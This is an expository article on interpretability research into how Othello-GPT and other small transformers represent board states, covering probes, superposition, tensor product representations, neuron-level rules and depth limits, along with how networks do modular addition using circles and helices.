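A linear probe for one Othello square has three directions, one for each label (empty, "mine" and "yours"), so the whole board takes 64 × 3 = 192. Two directions per square are enough to tell the labels apart. Nanda uses one that separates empty squares from occupied ones and another that separates "mine" from "yours". This gives 128 directions for the board, the same as the number of bits in two bitboards.

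In a bitboard of the player's own discs, bit 28 alone records whether there is one on a particular square. To read the same fact from Othello-GPT, a probe uses all 512 numbers in the activation vector, and each number can contribute to the readings for many squares. Nanda and colleagues found that probes trained on different layers have similar directions, so a direction works somewhat like an address, although a researcher has to train a probe to find it.

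A vector of 512 numbers has room for at most 512 directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more features than this if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, in which a feature that is present changes the readings of others that share part of its direction.

Suppose a network uses two numbers to store three yes-or-no facts. Each fact has its own direction, (1, 0), (-0.5, 0.87) or (-0.5, -0.87), spaced 120 degrees apart, and the network adds up the directions of the facts that are true.

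| True facts | Vector | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | -1 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| none | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a reading above 0.25 counts as "true", the first two rows are read correctly despite the interference. When all three facts are true, their directions cancel, and the vector is the same as when none are true. Superposition therefore works best when few of the stored facts are true at once.

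Board features aren't sparse enough to favor superposition. Every square is always empty, mine or yours, so 64 of the 192 labels are true in every position. The board doesn't need superposition either, since 512 dimensions have room for 192 directions at right angles. Othello-GPT may still not keep them at right angles, because the vector also has to hold whatever else the network computes.

Some overlap between stored directions is tolerable. Two random unit-length directions in 512 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.04, positive or negative. The other 63 squares together would then shift a reading that should be 1 by about 0.35. A trained probe can do better because it doesn't have to read a fact along the direction the network used to store it. If no stored direction is a combination of the others, which requires at least as many dimensions as stored directions, the probe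 can use reading directions that cancel the interference completely.

Overlap causes more trouble for edits, since a vector added to change one square can also shift the readings of others.

### Tensor products

A list of 192 directions doesn't show that "mine on E4" and "mine on E5" share a state, or that E4 and E5 are neighbours. A program's data layout includes both relationships, because an array uses the same code for a white disc on every square and a square's number determines its neighbours.

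In 1990, Paul Smolensky described a way to put such a structure into a vector, the tensor product representation. It gives each slot a vector and each possible value a vector, and stores a filled slot as their outer product, a matrix that contains every entry of the slot vector multiplied by every entry of the value vector. To store a whole table, it adds up these matrices. For a board with squares $s$ and states $y(s)$, this gives

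$$B = \sum_s r_s f_{y(s)}^{\top}$$

where $r_s$ is the vector for the square and $f_{y(s)}$ is the vector for its state.

Consider a board with only two squares, P and Q. Let their vectors be $r_P = (1, 0)$ and $r_Q = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let the states be mine = (1, 1), yours = (1, -1) and empty = (-1, 0). If P holds one of the player's own discs and Q is empty, the board is

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 & 0 \\ -0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 1 \\ -0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

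We read square Q by multiplying its vector by the matrix, which gives (-0.4, 0.6), and taking the dot product of the result with each state's vector. The scores are 0.2 for mine, -1.0 for yours and 0.4 for empty, so the answer is "empty" by a margin of only 0.2. The same steps for P give 1.4 for mine, -0.6 for yours and -0.4 for empty.

The margin at Q is narrow because the two square vectors overlap and interfere with each other. With $r_Q = (0, 1)$, the scores would be -1, -1 and 1, and the matrix would be exactly a mailbox, with one row for each square holding the code for its state. With more overlap, such as $r_Q = (0.8, 0.6)$, the reading fails: "mine" would score 0.6 and "empty" only 0.2, so Q would be misread as "mine".

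Andrew Lee, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg applied this idea to Othello-GPT in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. Their probe uses a table of weights to convert the 512-number activation vector into a small matrix $B$. It then scores each state $c$ of each square $s$ as in the example, by computing $r_s^{\top} B f_c$. Training sets the table of weights, the 64 square vectors and the three state vectors. In the version they studied most closely, a square vector has 52 numbers and a state vector has two, so $B$ has to encode the entire board in 52 × 2 = 104 numbers.

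The main argument for this structure is that the probe needs fewer parameters than a list of directions. A list of 192 directions takes 192 × 512 = 98,304 weights. The tensor product probe uses 56,582, of which 53,248 are for the conversion, 3,328 for the squares and 6 for the states. Lee and colleagues compared it with the linear probe at the seventh layer, and with reduced versions of the linear probe.

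| Probe | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 192 directions | 98,304 | 99% |
| Tensor product, 52 × 2 | 56,582 | 99% |
| Linear, reduced to rank 80 | about 56,300 | 85% |
| Linear, reduced to rank 120 | about 84,500 | 99% |

Lee and colleagues tested whether the 192 directions contain so much repetition that any method of compression would work. They used a standard method, truncated singular value decomposition, to build the directions out of a smaller number of shared ones. At the size of the tensor product probe, the compressed probe lost 14 percentage points of accuracy. The comparison is slightly unfair to the standard method, however, because a rank-80 probe computes its scores from only 80 numbers about the board, while the tensor product probe uses 104. Truncation also preserves the weights of a finished probe as closely as possible, which isn't the same as preserving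 its accuracy, so a rank-80 probe trained from scratch might do better than 85%.

The reduction to 52 numbers per square matters because a tensor product probe with 64 could reproduce the linear probes exactly in another notation, so its success would show nothing new. With 52, the vectors of the 64 squares have to overlap. Lee and colleagues also trained a probe with 56 numbers per square, where the vectors still have to overlap, and the directions they calculated from its parameters were very similar to those of the separately trained linear probes. Edits made through the matrix of the 52-number probe changed the predicted moves as intended, with almost no errors.

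Some of what the probe learned resembles how people describe the board. It represents each state with two numbers, and the main axis separates empty from occupied while the other separates mine from yours. Accuracy fell when each state had only one number. Lee and colleagues built another version with separate vectors for the eight rows and eight columns, and it was nearly as accurate as the best probes. Among the squares with the most similar vectors, about 60% were neighbours on the board, and most of the others lay on the same row, column or diagonal.

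A probe could pick up this geometry from the games, because neighbouring discs often have the same colour. Lee and colleagues therefore trained two control probes. For the first, they coloured each square independently at random, which removes any relation between neighbours. For the second, they used boards from real games but replaced the network's activations with an artificial code, in which each combination of square and state had its own random vector and a board was the sum of 64 of them. Both probes reached 99% accuracy on their own data. The distance between two squares, in rows and columns, explained 54% of the variation in the similarity of their vectors for Othello-GPT, 24% for the artificial code and 3% for the randomly coloured boards. The games therefore account for some of the geometry, but a good part of it comes from the network.

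In a program's usual numbering of squares, h4 and a5 are consecutive although they are on opposite sides of the board. The vectors Othello-GPT learns for squares tend to be similar when the squares are close together, with no false neighbours of this kind built in. But a program can move one square along a row or column by adding 1 or 8, and nobody has shown that Othello-GPT has an equally simple operation on its square vectors.

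Lee and colleagues show that Othello-GPT's directions can be factored into square vectors and state vectors. They explicitly don't claim that the network stores its board as a tensor product or multiplies these vectors together. They also had to know in advance that the board consists of squares and states, because the probe's design includes that division.

### Whether the probe computes the board itself

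A sufficiently powerful probe could work out the board on its own. Nanda describes the extreme case, in which the probe is a large network that extracts the list of moves from the activations and calculates the position from them. Its accuracy would be excellent even if the original network had never computed a board.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to test how much a probe can learn without relying on what the network has learned. The researcher replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones and trains the same probe again. If the probe learns the arbitrary labels about as well, its own capacity may explain its success on the real ones. Linear probes are less open to this objection than nonlinear ones because they can only compute weighted sums, and a weighted sum of the moves is not enough to work out which discs a move turns over.

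As another check, Li and colleagues probed an untrained network, where switching from a linear to a nonlinear probe reduced the lowest error only from 26.7% to 25.4%. If the nonlinear probe could calculate the board from traces of the moves, it should have done so to some extent here too. Nanda and colleagues report a much lower baseline, an accuracy of only 34% to 37% for linear probes on an untrained network. This is worse than answering "empty" every time, which scores about 53% on the positions Li and colleagues used. The baseline of Li and colleagues is therefore more demanding and the better comparison.

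Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can't completely settle the question, because the trained network might preserve the moves in a tidier form than random weights do, making it easier for a probe to calculate the board. Another test is to leave out the network and see how well a probe does with simple information about the moves. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) does this for several published probe results, including those for Othello-GPT.

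Garg's method places each probe between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the accuracy that a classifier can reach from a restricted description of the input, and the ceiling is the best accuracy possible from the full input. The score is the share of the distance between them that the probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For Othello the ceiling is exactly 100%, because the moves determine the board. To set the floor, Garg tested classifiers on three increasingly detailed descriptions. Given only the number of moves played and the position of the square, a classifier reached 62% accuracy. Adding facts about the last four moves raised this to 66%. Adding whether anyone had played on the square, which player had done so and how long ago gave a floor of about 80%. This last description amounts to a board on which no disc was ever flipped.

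| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | $U$ | Nonlinear probe | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| black, white, empty | 80% | 74% | -0.30 | 89% | 0.45 |
| mine, yours, empty | 81% | 99% | 0.92 | 98% | 0.92 |

The linear black/white probe does worse than a classifier that ignores flips. In Garg's test positions, 46% of the squares were empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed disc colours at random would score 46% plus half of the remaining 54%, or 73%. This is almost exactly the linear probe's 74%, so that accuracy reflects almost nothing about the colours. The exclusive-or explanation predicts this result, since a linear probe can detect whether a square is occupied but not which colour the disc has.

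With mine/yours labels, the linear probe closes 92% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. Most of that gap comes from the effects of flips, which the floor leaves out and a linear probe can't calculate. This is strong evidence that the network calculates them.

The nonlinear probe's score of 0.45 on black/white labels probably understates what such probes can do. Garg trained the probe on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues used, and it reached 89% accuracy where theirs reached 98.3%. With the same floor, 98.3% would give a score of about 0.91. All these scores depend on the choice of floor, and Garg notes that a better classifier could raise the floor and so lower the scores. They measure only what a probe can decode, and the evidence that Othello-GPT uses its board comes from the edits.

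The same comparison would be useful for general language models. If the text of a game contains "Nf3", a knight may well still be on f3, and a probe can use this even if the model hasn't worked out the position. A floor for Modenbach's 737 probes would have to include the last piece that the text places on each square, ignoring later captures or departures.

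## How the board is updated after each move

A hand-written Othello program keeps one board and changes a few of its entries after each move. In Othello-GPT, the vector for each move starts with only that move and its place in the move sequence, so the network has only eight layers in which to work out the whole board again for each move.

### One move in a program

At the start of an Othello game, White has discs on d4 and e5, and Black has discs on e4 and d5. Suppose Black opens on d3. The program scans outwards from d3 in eight directions, passing over white discs until it reaches something else. If it reaches a black disc, it turns over the white discs it passed. If it reaches an empty square or the edge of the board, it changes nothing in that direction.

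| Direction from d3 | Squares read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Down | d4 (white), d5 (black) | turn over d4 |
| Down and right | e4 (black) | no white disc in between |
| The other six | c2, d2, e2, c3, e3, c4 (all empty) | nothing |

The program has read nine squares and changes two. With a1 as bit 0, d3 is bit 19 and d4 is bit 27, so the bitboards change like this:

```
             Black                 White
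before d3    0x0000000810000000    0x0000001008000000
after d3     0x0000000818080000    0x0000001000000000
```

The same few lines of code work for every square and every length of line, with the starting square as a variable.

The scan is only correct if the board is up to date. If White replies on c3, it captures d4 along the diagonal to e5, but only because Black's move has just turned d4 black. A program applies the moves in order, so its board is always up to date, but a full game can take 60 updates, each depending on the one before.

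### Rebuilding the board in eight layers

Each layer of a transformer processes all the moves in parallel, so attention can use the vectors of earlier moves only in the form they had when they entered that layer. If the board after move 19 is complete only at the end of the sixth layer, the vector for move 20 can't use it until the seventh, when the board after move 20 should already be complete. Commenters on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) concluded from this that eight layers are too few for the program's procedure, which takes 60 steps in a row, and that whatever attention fetches from earlier moves must come from boards that are still incomplete.

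Finding the occupied squares is easy, because they don't depend on the order of the moves. According to the working note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, each move's vector contains the move's square from the start, and attention heads in the first layer copy this information to the vectors of later moves.

Disc colours are harder to update. Maar (2025) suggests in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* that attention copies each disc's colour from earlier vectors as a kind of weighted average. Recent moves usually count for more than distant ones, and a move that flipped the disc counts the most. Most heads attend mainly to one player's moves, which suits the mine/yours encoding because a head can copy labels from two moves back unchanged but has to reverse labels from one move back.

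In one of Maar's examples, the network's reading for d4 changes twice within the second layer. (This section uses ordinary notation. Research on Othello-GPT often labels the rows A to H and the columns 0 to 7, which makes this square D3.) The reading starts as "yours". Attention changes it to "mine", apparently because a move three steps earlier had turned the disc over. The feed-forward block then changes it back to "yours", because the latest move captured the disc. A single neuron causes most of this last change. It seems to respond when a player places a disc on f6, g7 or h8 and already has one on c3, on the other side of d4 along the same diagonal.

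Maar tested the account of attention by reducing the residual stream to the directions for "mine", "yours" and "just flipped" and the average activation vector, then passing the result through the attention blocks. Over 64,000 games, probes read the same colour from this output as from the real one on 81.8% of occupied squares, and on 76.8% with the "just flipped" direction alone. Guessing between two colours would give about 50%, so the account captures much of what attention does, but Maar calls it a rough approximation.

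### Narrow rules in single neurons

Lin and colleagues propose that Othello-GPT computes the state of the board with many rules, each covering a small part of the board. They look for these rules in the 2,048 neurons of each layer's feed-forward block. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries in the activation vector and, when the sum is high enough, adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the residual stream.

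Their main example is L1N421, which is neuron 421 in the second layer (layer 1, counting from 0). *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a working note linked from the post, describes the neuron's rule. If a player has just moved on e1, and e2 and e3 are occupied, the neuron shifts the readings for e2, e3 and e4 towards "yours", which here means belonging to the player who has just moved.

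The neuron gets its inputs from the first layer:

1. The move on e1 activates a neuron that detects this move, which raises the activation of L1N421.
2. Another first-layer neuron, L0N377, lowers the activation of L1N421 if e2 is still empty.
3. Three attention heads switch L0N377 off if someone has already played on e2. They do this by bringing in a strong negative signal from the vector for that earlier move.

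The note doesn't trace how the network checks e3. The network doesn't need to check e4, because e4 is one of the four central squares, which are never empty.

A program's scan from e1 would also check the colours of the discs, but the neuron L1N421 responds whenever e2 and e3 are occupied. The note covers 50 games. In six of them, e2 or e3 was empty when a player moved on e1, and the neuron correctly stayed inactive. In another seven, at least one of those discs belonged to the next player after the move, so the rule was wrong, but the neuron responded anyway. Later layers corrected the readings, by the fifth layer at the latest.

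Even when the rule is right, it accounts for only part of the change in a square's reading. In the position where the researchers found it, its share is 20% to 25% for e3, and two other neurons that affect the same column contribute more. Lin and colleagues also found that readings for many squares go up and down repeatedly over the first five layers, as one would expect if the network adds up many rules that are each only usually right.

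There is more evidence for how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal, one for each combination of square, direction and number of captured discs. They looked for neurons that are active exactly when one of a small group of these patterns is on the board. They scored the neurons by F1, which combines the share of activations that are correct with the share of cases the neuron detects, and is 1 for a perfect detector. They found 610 neurons with scores above 0.99.

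In the fifth to seventh layers, neurons that each support a single move and score above 0.99 covered 75.2% of the patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 and including all neurons raised coverage to 90.6%. If these percentages are of all 1,036 patterns, they slightly understate the coverage, because 76 of the patterns belong to the central squares, where nobody can play.

Switching off any one of these neurons has little effect. For neurons in the fourth to seventh layers, it reduced the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average. In the last layer it raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons normally lower it. Lin and colleagues suggest that the last-layer neurons even out the probabilities, since a network trained on random games does best by giving every legal move the same probability.

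### Decision trees for neurons

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* replaced the search for single examples with an automatic method. For each neuron, the researchers used 6,000 games to fit a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activation using up to four yes-or-no tests of the position. A test can check the contents of a square, the latest move, or whether that move turned over a particular disc. Each path through the tree that ends in a high activation can be written as a rule, such as "c1 is empty, d2 is yours and e3 is mine".

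The researchers counted a neuron as explained if its tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in its activation ($R^2 > 0.7$). In the sixth layer, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) met this threshold. When they replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons or fixed them at their average activations, accuracy fell sharply, especially in the sixth and seventh layers. The trees therefore preserve most of what these neurons contribute to predicting legal moves.

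A second experiment tested whether individual rules work as the trees indicate. For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one on a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose rules matched one pattern, then compared positions containing only that pattern with control positions containing only the other.

| Result of switching off the neurons | Matching pattern | Control pattern |
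|---|---|---|
| Average drop in the move's probability | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Cases where it fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% |
| Cases where it fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% |

The effect on the matching pattern was about twice as large by the first measure and four times as large by the last. When the 12 squares around the centre, where the neurons' roles seem to overlap more, were excluded, the last measure showed a tenfold difference (7.7% against 0.76%). So the neurons are fairly specific to their patterns. But in most cases the move kept more than 10% of its original probability, so the researchers conclude that the network has other mechanisms for finding the same moves.

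These trees take the finished board as input, so they are better evidence of how the network uses the board than of how it builds it. Maar tested the building stage directly by assigning neurons to rules for turning discs over. Each rule specified a disc at the far end of a line, a direction, and the number of discs to turn over. For each move, Maar kept only the neurons assigned to the rules that applied and set the rest to their average activations. This reproduced the flips no better than setting every neuron to its average, except in later layers, where the method kept many neurons.

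Maar regards this as mild evidence against Lin and colleagues' account, but mentions that the code may have had a bug. The test was also severe, because if neurons like L1N421 often respond wrongly and other neurons correct them, removing those other neurons should produce errors even if the network does work by narrow rules.

### One general rule or many local ones

Othello-GPT may instead have learned one general rule for capturing discs, and what looks like a collection of local rules may be that rule applied in different places. One commenter on the post by Lin and colleagues points out that a processor also runs a program's nested loops as a long series of local checks. If the checks all ran in parallel, nobody could recognise the loop from their order. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate all the local rules.

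A short rule generates all 1,036 patterns for legal moves by combining every square, every direction and every possible number of captured discs. The network has accurate detectors for most of these patterns. A person writing a transformer's weights by hand might produce similar detectors, because each neuron in a feed-forward block has its own weights for the whole vector, so a detector for one corner can't be reused in another. AlphaZero's convolutional layers, by contrast, reuse the same weights at every square.

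The interpretation that the network follows a general rule is weaker for the update itself. The rule that L1N421 applies isn't a special case of the capture rule, because it ignores colour, and Lin and colleagues found that it doesn't carry over to other parts of the board. The limits of the architecture suggest why such rules are useful. An exact rule would need the colours before the latest move, which aren't yet complete in the second layer. Information about which squares are occupied is already available there, so the network can compute a good approximation and correct it later.

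On this evidence, Othello-GPT is best described as a large set of local rules that together behave almost like the general rule. These local rules are partly approximate when they update the board and more exact when they find legal moves. However, the evidence for the update stage consists of only one working note and one failed test, and nobody has rebuilt the network's board computation from a list of its rules.

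### Limits of a fixed number of layers

The theory of finite automata describes this situation more generally. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and a rule for how each input changes the state. In 2022, Bingbin Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can reproduce $T$ steps of any such machine with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of $T$. In this solution, which they call a shortcut, the transformer combines steps in pairs, then combines the pairs, and so on. Six rounds would cover 60 moves, since $2^6 = 64$.

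The network in the proof is impractical for Othello because each combined step must specify the outcome for every possible starting state, so the network's width grows with the number of states. The 64 squares have $3^{64}$ combinations of contents, or about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$. A network with 512 numbers per vector needs a shortcut that exploits the structure of the game.

William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal argued in 2024 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't track every kind of state over sequences of unlimited length, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. Their standard example is tracking the order of five objects through a series of rearrangements. Chess poses the same kind of problem when the notation gives only each move's starting and destination squares. The limit doesn't apply to games with a maximum length, such as Othello,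 but it suggests that a transformer should have more trouble tracking the board as games get longer.

In their earlier chess study, Toshniwal and colleagues used this notation to give a model the moves so far and the starting square of the next one, then checked whether the model named a legal destination. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, ask for the whole position instead. Their models receive the moves of a game and, after each one, output 75 labels covering the 64 squares, the side to move, castling rights, en passant and the move counters. An answer counts as exact only if all 75 labels are right.

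Walker and Lyons trained a transformer and three recurrent networks on 10 million human games. A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, called its state, and updates it after each move, much as a program updates its board. The table shows the percentage of positions each network got exactly right. The last column shows the percentage of random games without any errors.

| Network | Human games, 1 layer | Human games, 2 layers | Human games, 6 layers | Random games, 6 layers | Whole random games, 6 layers |
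|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 26.7% | 74.4% | 99.96% | 72.9% | 4.9% |
| SLiCE (recurrent) | 41.2% | 96.6% | 99.95% | 73.5% | 4.4% |
| Mamba-3 (recurrent) | 52.0% | 98.1% | 99.99% | 81.1% | 10.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet (recurrent) | 49.5% | 99.1% | 99.96% | 61.2% | 5.7% |

The transformer is well behind with one or two layers, as expected if it needs depth to make up for having no running state. With six layers, all four networks are nearly perfect on human games, but none is reliable on games of random legal moves, even though every move in those games also appears in the training data.

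Much of this failure is due to the length of the games. The random games average 328 moves, counting each player's moves separately, and the human games average 69. When Walker and Lyons cut the random games to the lengths of the human ones, the six-layer networks got between 96.6% and 99.0% of positions exactly right. Gated DeltaNet ranked second on the shortened games and last on the full ones, so a network can apply the rules well over 70 moves and still fail to track the position accurately over 300.

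A running state isn't enough by itself, because the network must also be able to update it in the right way. The recurrent networks in this comparison update their state roughly as follows:

$$h_t = A(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the state after move $t$, and the move $x_t$ determines the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$. The move `g1f3` doesn't name a piece, so the network has to copy whatever was on g1 to f3. A diagonal $A$ can only rescale each number in the state separately, so nothing stored for g1 can reach the numbers for f3 in that step. On the shortened random games, SLiCE with a less restricted matrix beat its diagonal version by 5 to 22 percentage points, depending on size. The less restricted version also has more parameters, which may explain some of the difference.

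Walker and Lyons trained their networks on the correct board after every move, whereas Othello-GPT was trained only on moves. The scores of Walker and Lyons's networks therefore measure how well each design can track a position when trained directly to do so, and a network that has to learn the board from moves alone might do worse.

### Separating the rules from the board

In a program, the board and the rules are separate, so a programmer can change the routine that turns over discs and keep the same array. *MetaOthello* tested whether transformers have a similar separation by training single networks on games from two rule sets at once. In the NoMidFlip variant, a move turns over only the two outermost discs of a captured line. In DelFlank, captured discs leave the board, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs.

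The networks mostly used the same directions for both games. For ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip, the probe directions for each label had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means identical) in early and late layers. For DelFlank, the similarity was about 0.67. A single rotation of all the directions in a layer raised it above 0.90 in most layers, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated in the same way. Edits using one game's directions also worked nearly as well in the other game.

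The same moves can still produce different boards in the two games. If a player captures three discs in a row, the middle one changes colour in ordinary Othello but not in NoMidFlip, and the list of moves may not show which game is being played. The network's directions for the two games differed most on the squares where the disc colours were most likely to differ.

A small part of the network determines which rules apply. The fourth layer's feed-forward block writes most of the information about which game it is, and one attention head in the fifth layer passes it on. The researchers changed this circuit's activations on lists of moves that were legal in both games, then measured how the network split probability between next moves legal only in ordinary Othello and those legal only in NoMidFlip. Ordinary Othello's share was 48% without the change, 68% when they pushed the circuit towards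 ordinary Othello, and 1% when they pushed it towards NoMidFlip. The circuit works somewhat like a program's setting for the current variant, except that the network has to infer the setting from the moves.

DelFlank shows that the network doesn't always keep both boards available. Random DelFlank games soon include moves that are illegal in ordinary Othello. Of 20 million such games, only about 19 would still be legal in both after ten moves. When the researchers gave the network longer move lists that were legal in both games, probes read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Pushing the second layer towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77%. The network had settled on one game early, since training almost never rewarded tracking both.

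A program can also use its rules to reject an illegal move before changing the board, but Othello-GPT has to process whatever move it receives. *From States to Dynamics* tested Othello-GPT on three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing where no disc can be captured, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent. The researchers replaced one move in each legal game with an illegal one and trained linear probes on the resulting activation vectors in the sixth layer.

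A probe that distinguished legal from illegal moves was right 89% of the time on new games. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one, was 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A second probe, which also identified the violation, was right 78% of the time. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, which a hand-written program can reject with a single look-up. This is probably because the probe reads the vector after the move, when the square is occupied whether or not the move was legal.

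The researchers also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation vector $z$ changes from one move to the next:

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$$

The detector compares each step with the usual length at that point in legal games. It then checks whether the steps over the four moves starting with the suspect one are shorter than those over the previous four. Its AUROC was about 0.68 overall, 0.76 for moves that capture nothing and 0.60 for moves to occupied squares. The researchers then measured the steps in the features of eight sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each vector as a sum of learned features. The best autoencoder raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75.

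The detector is far too unreliable to check whether moves are legal. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, it caught 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of legal ones. It also depends on the moves that follow. The researchers took these unchanged from the original game, so the detector may partly be responding to later moves that no longer fit the board. The researchers didn't test whether changing these activations affects the network's predictions, and the results don't show that Othello-GPT itself uses any signal that a move was illegal.

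## Numbers as integers and numbers as angles

A researcher can match Othello-GPT's board representation to a program's square by square, because both record what is on each square. In arithmetic, a network's representation can differ much more from a program's, and the network can still give the right answer every time. A program stores an integer in binary and adds with carries, whereas several networks have learned to store numbers as angles.

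The clearest case is addition modulo a fixed number, where only the remainder counts, as with hours on a clock. To add 9 and 5 modulo 12, a program adds the binary numbers and subtracts 12 if the result is 12 or more:

```
   1001      9
 + 0101      5
   1110     14
 - 1100     12
   0010      2
```

### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out how it did so. The network places each number on a set of circles. For example, on the simplest circle for addition modulo 12, each step of 1 is a turn of 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. Because a full turn returns to the same position, this method needs no carries and no test for results of 12 or more.

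The network stores each angle as a pair of coordinates, its cosine and sine. It finds the coordinates of the sum by multiplying those of the two inputs:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here $w$ is the angle of one step. The coordinates of 9 are (0, -1) and those of 5 are (-0.87, 0.5), so the formulas give (0.5, 0.87), which is the point at 60°. The network then scores every possible answer $c$ by how well its angle matches:

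$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{P}$$

$P$ is the modulus, and the sum runs over several circles, each with its own frequency $k$ and weight $\alpha_k$. In the single-circle example, 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores -1.

With 113 numbers, one circle isn't enough in practice. Neighbouring points are only 3.2° apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the next best 0.998, and a little noise could reverse them. Changing the frequency doesn't help, because it only reorders the numbers on the same 113 points. The network therefore combined five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). At frequency 14, adding 1 turns the point by about 45°. A wrong answer close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on others. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong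 answer about 2.6.

As evidence for this account, Nanda and colleagues found that the score formula with five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs made the predictions clearly worse, while removing everything else reduced the prediction error by 70%. The network also doesn't rely on memorised sums. It saw only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in training and memorised those first, but it later reached nearly 100% accuracy on the rest.

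### A second algorithm on the same circles

Training can also produce a different algorithm for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. A transformer with ordinary attention used the method above, which they call the Clock. Another network, whose attention weights they fixed in advance, also placed the numbers on circles but used the circles differently, in a method they call the Pizza.

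The Pizza algorithm averages the two points. In the example with 12 numbers, the average of 9 and 5 is (-0.43, -0.25), a point inside the circle at 210°. The average of 0 and 2 lies at 30°, on the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its average on this line, so the network only has to identify the line. It can do this by doubling the angle, because twice 210° is 420°, which is the same angle as twice 30°. The Clock algorithm has to multiply its two inputs, which attention can do. Because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, the Pizza algorithm can use absolute values instead, which feed-forward blocks compute easily.

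The Pizza method works poorly on pairs of opposite numbers. The average of 3 and 9 is the centre of the circle, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums are 0 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs cause similar errors. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the Pizza network's main circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, and with six it was 100%. The Clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

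Many networks used neither algorithm in a recognisable form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers met the researchers' test for circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The test is strict because it requires the four main components of the number vectors to be almost pure waves, so some of the other networks may still use circles in part. In others, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of these networks' algorithms for later work.

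*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm at a more abstract level. Each frequency narrows down the answer, much as several remainders together determine a number in the Chinese remainder theorem. Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

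### Helices in language models

General language models add ordinary numbers, with no fixed modulus. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three such models on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They describe a model's vector for a number $a$ using nine quantities, which are $a$ itself and the cosine and sine of $2\pi a/T$ for $T$ = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each cosine and sine pair places $a$ on a circle. A line and one circle together make a helix, and the paper uses "helix" for the line with all four circles.

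On the circle with period 10, a number's angle gives its units digit. For 37 + 45, the angles are 252° and 180°, which add up to 432°. This is the same as 72°, the position of 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 133.2° and 162°, which add up to 295.2°, the position of 82. All four circles repeat every 100, so 82 and 182 have the same angles and differ only in their position on the line.

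To test whether a model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a different sum, such as 12 + 45. They replaced its vector for 12 with the helix's version of 37 and measured how much the score for 82 rose. For comparison, they inserted the model's own vector for 37, and then a version of that vector reduced to its nine principal components, a standard summary made without assumptions about numbers. The table shows the largest average rise at any layer, for addition and five other tasks.

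| Task | Model's own vector | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
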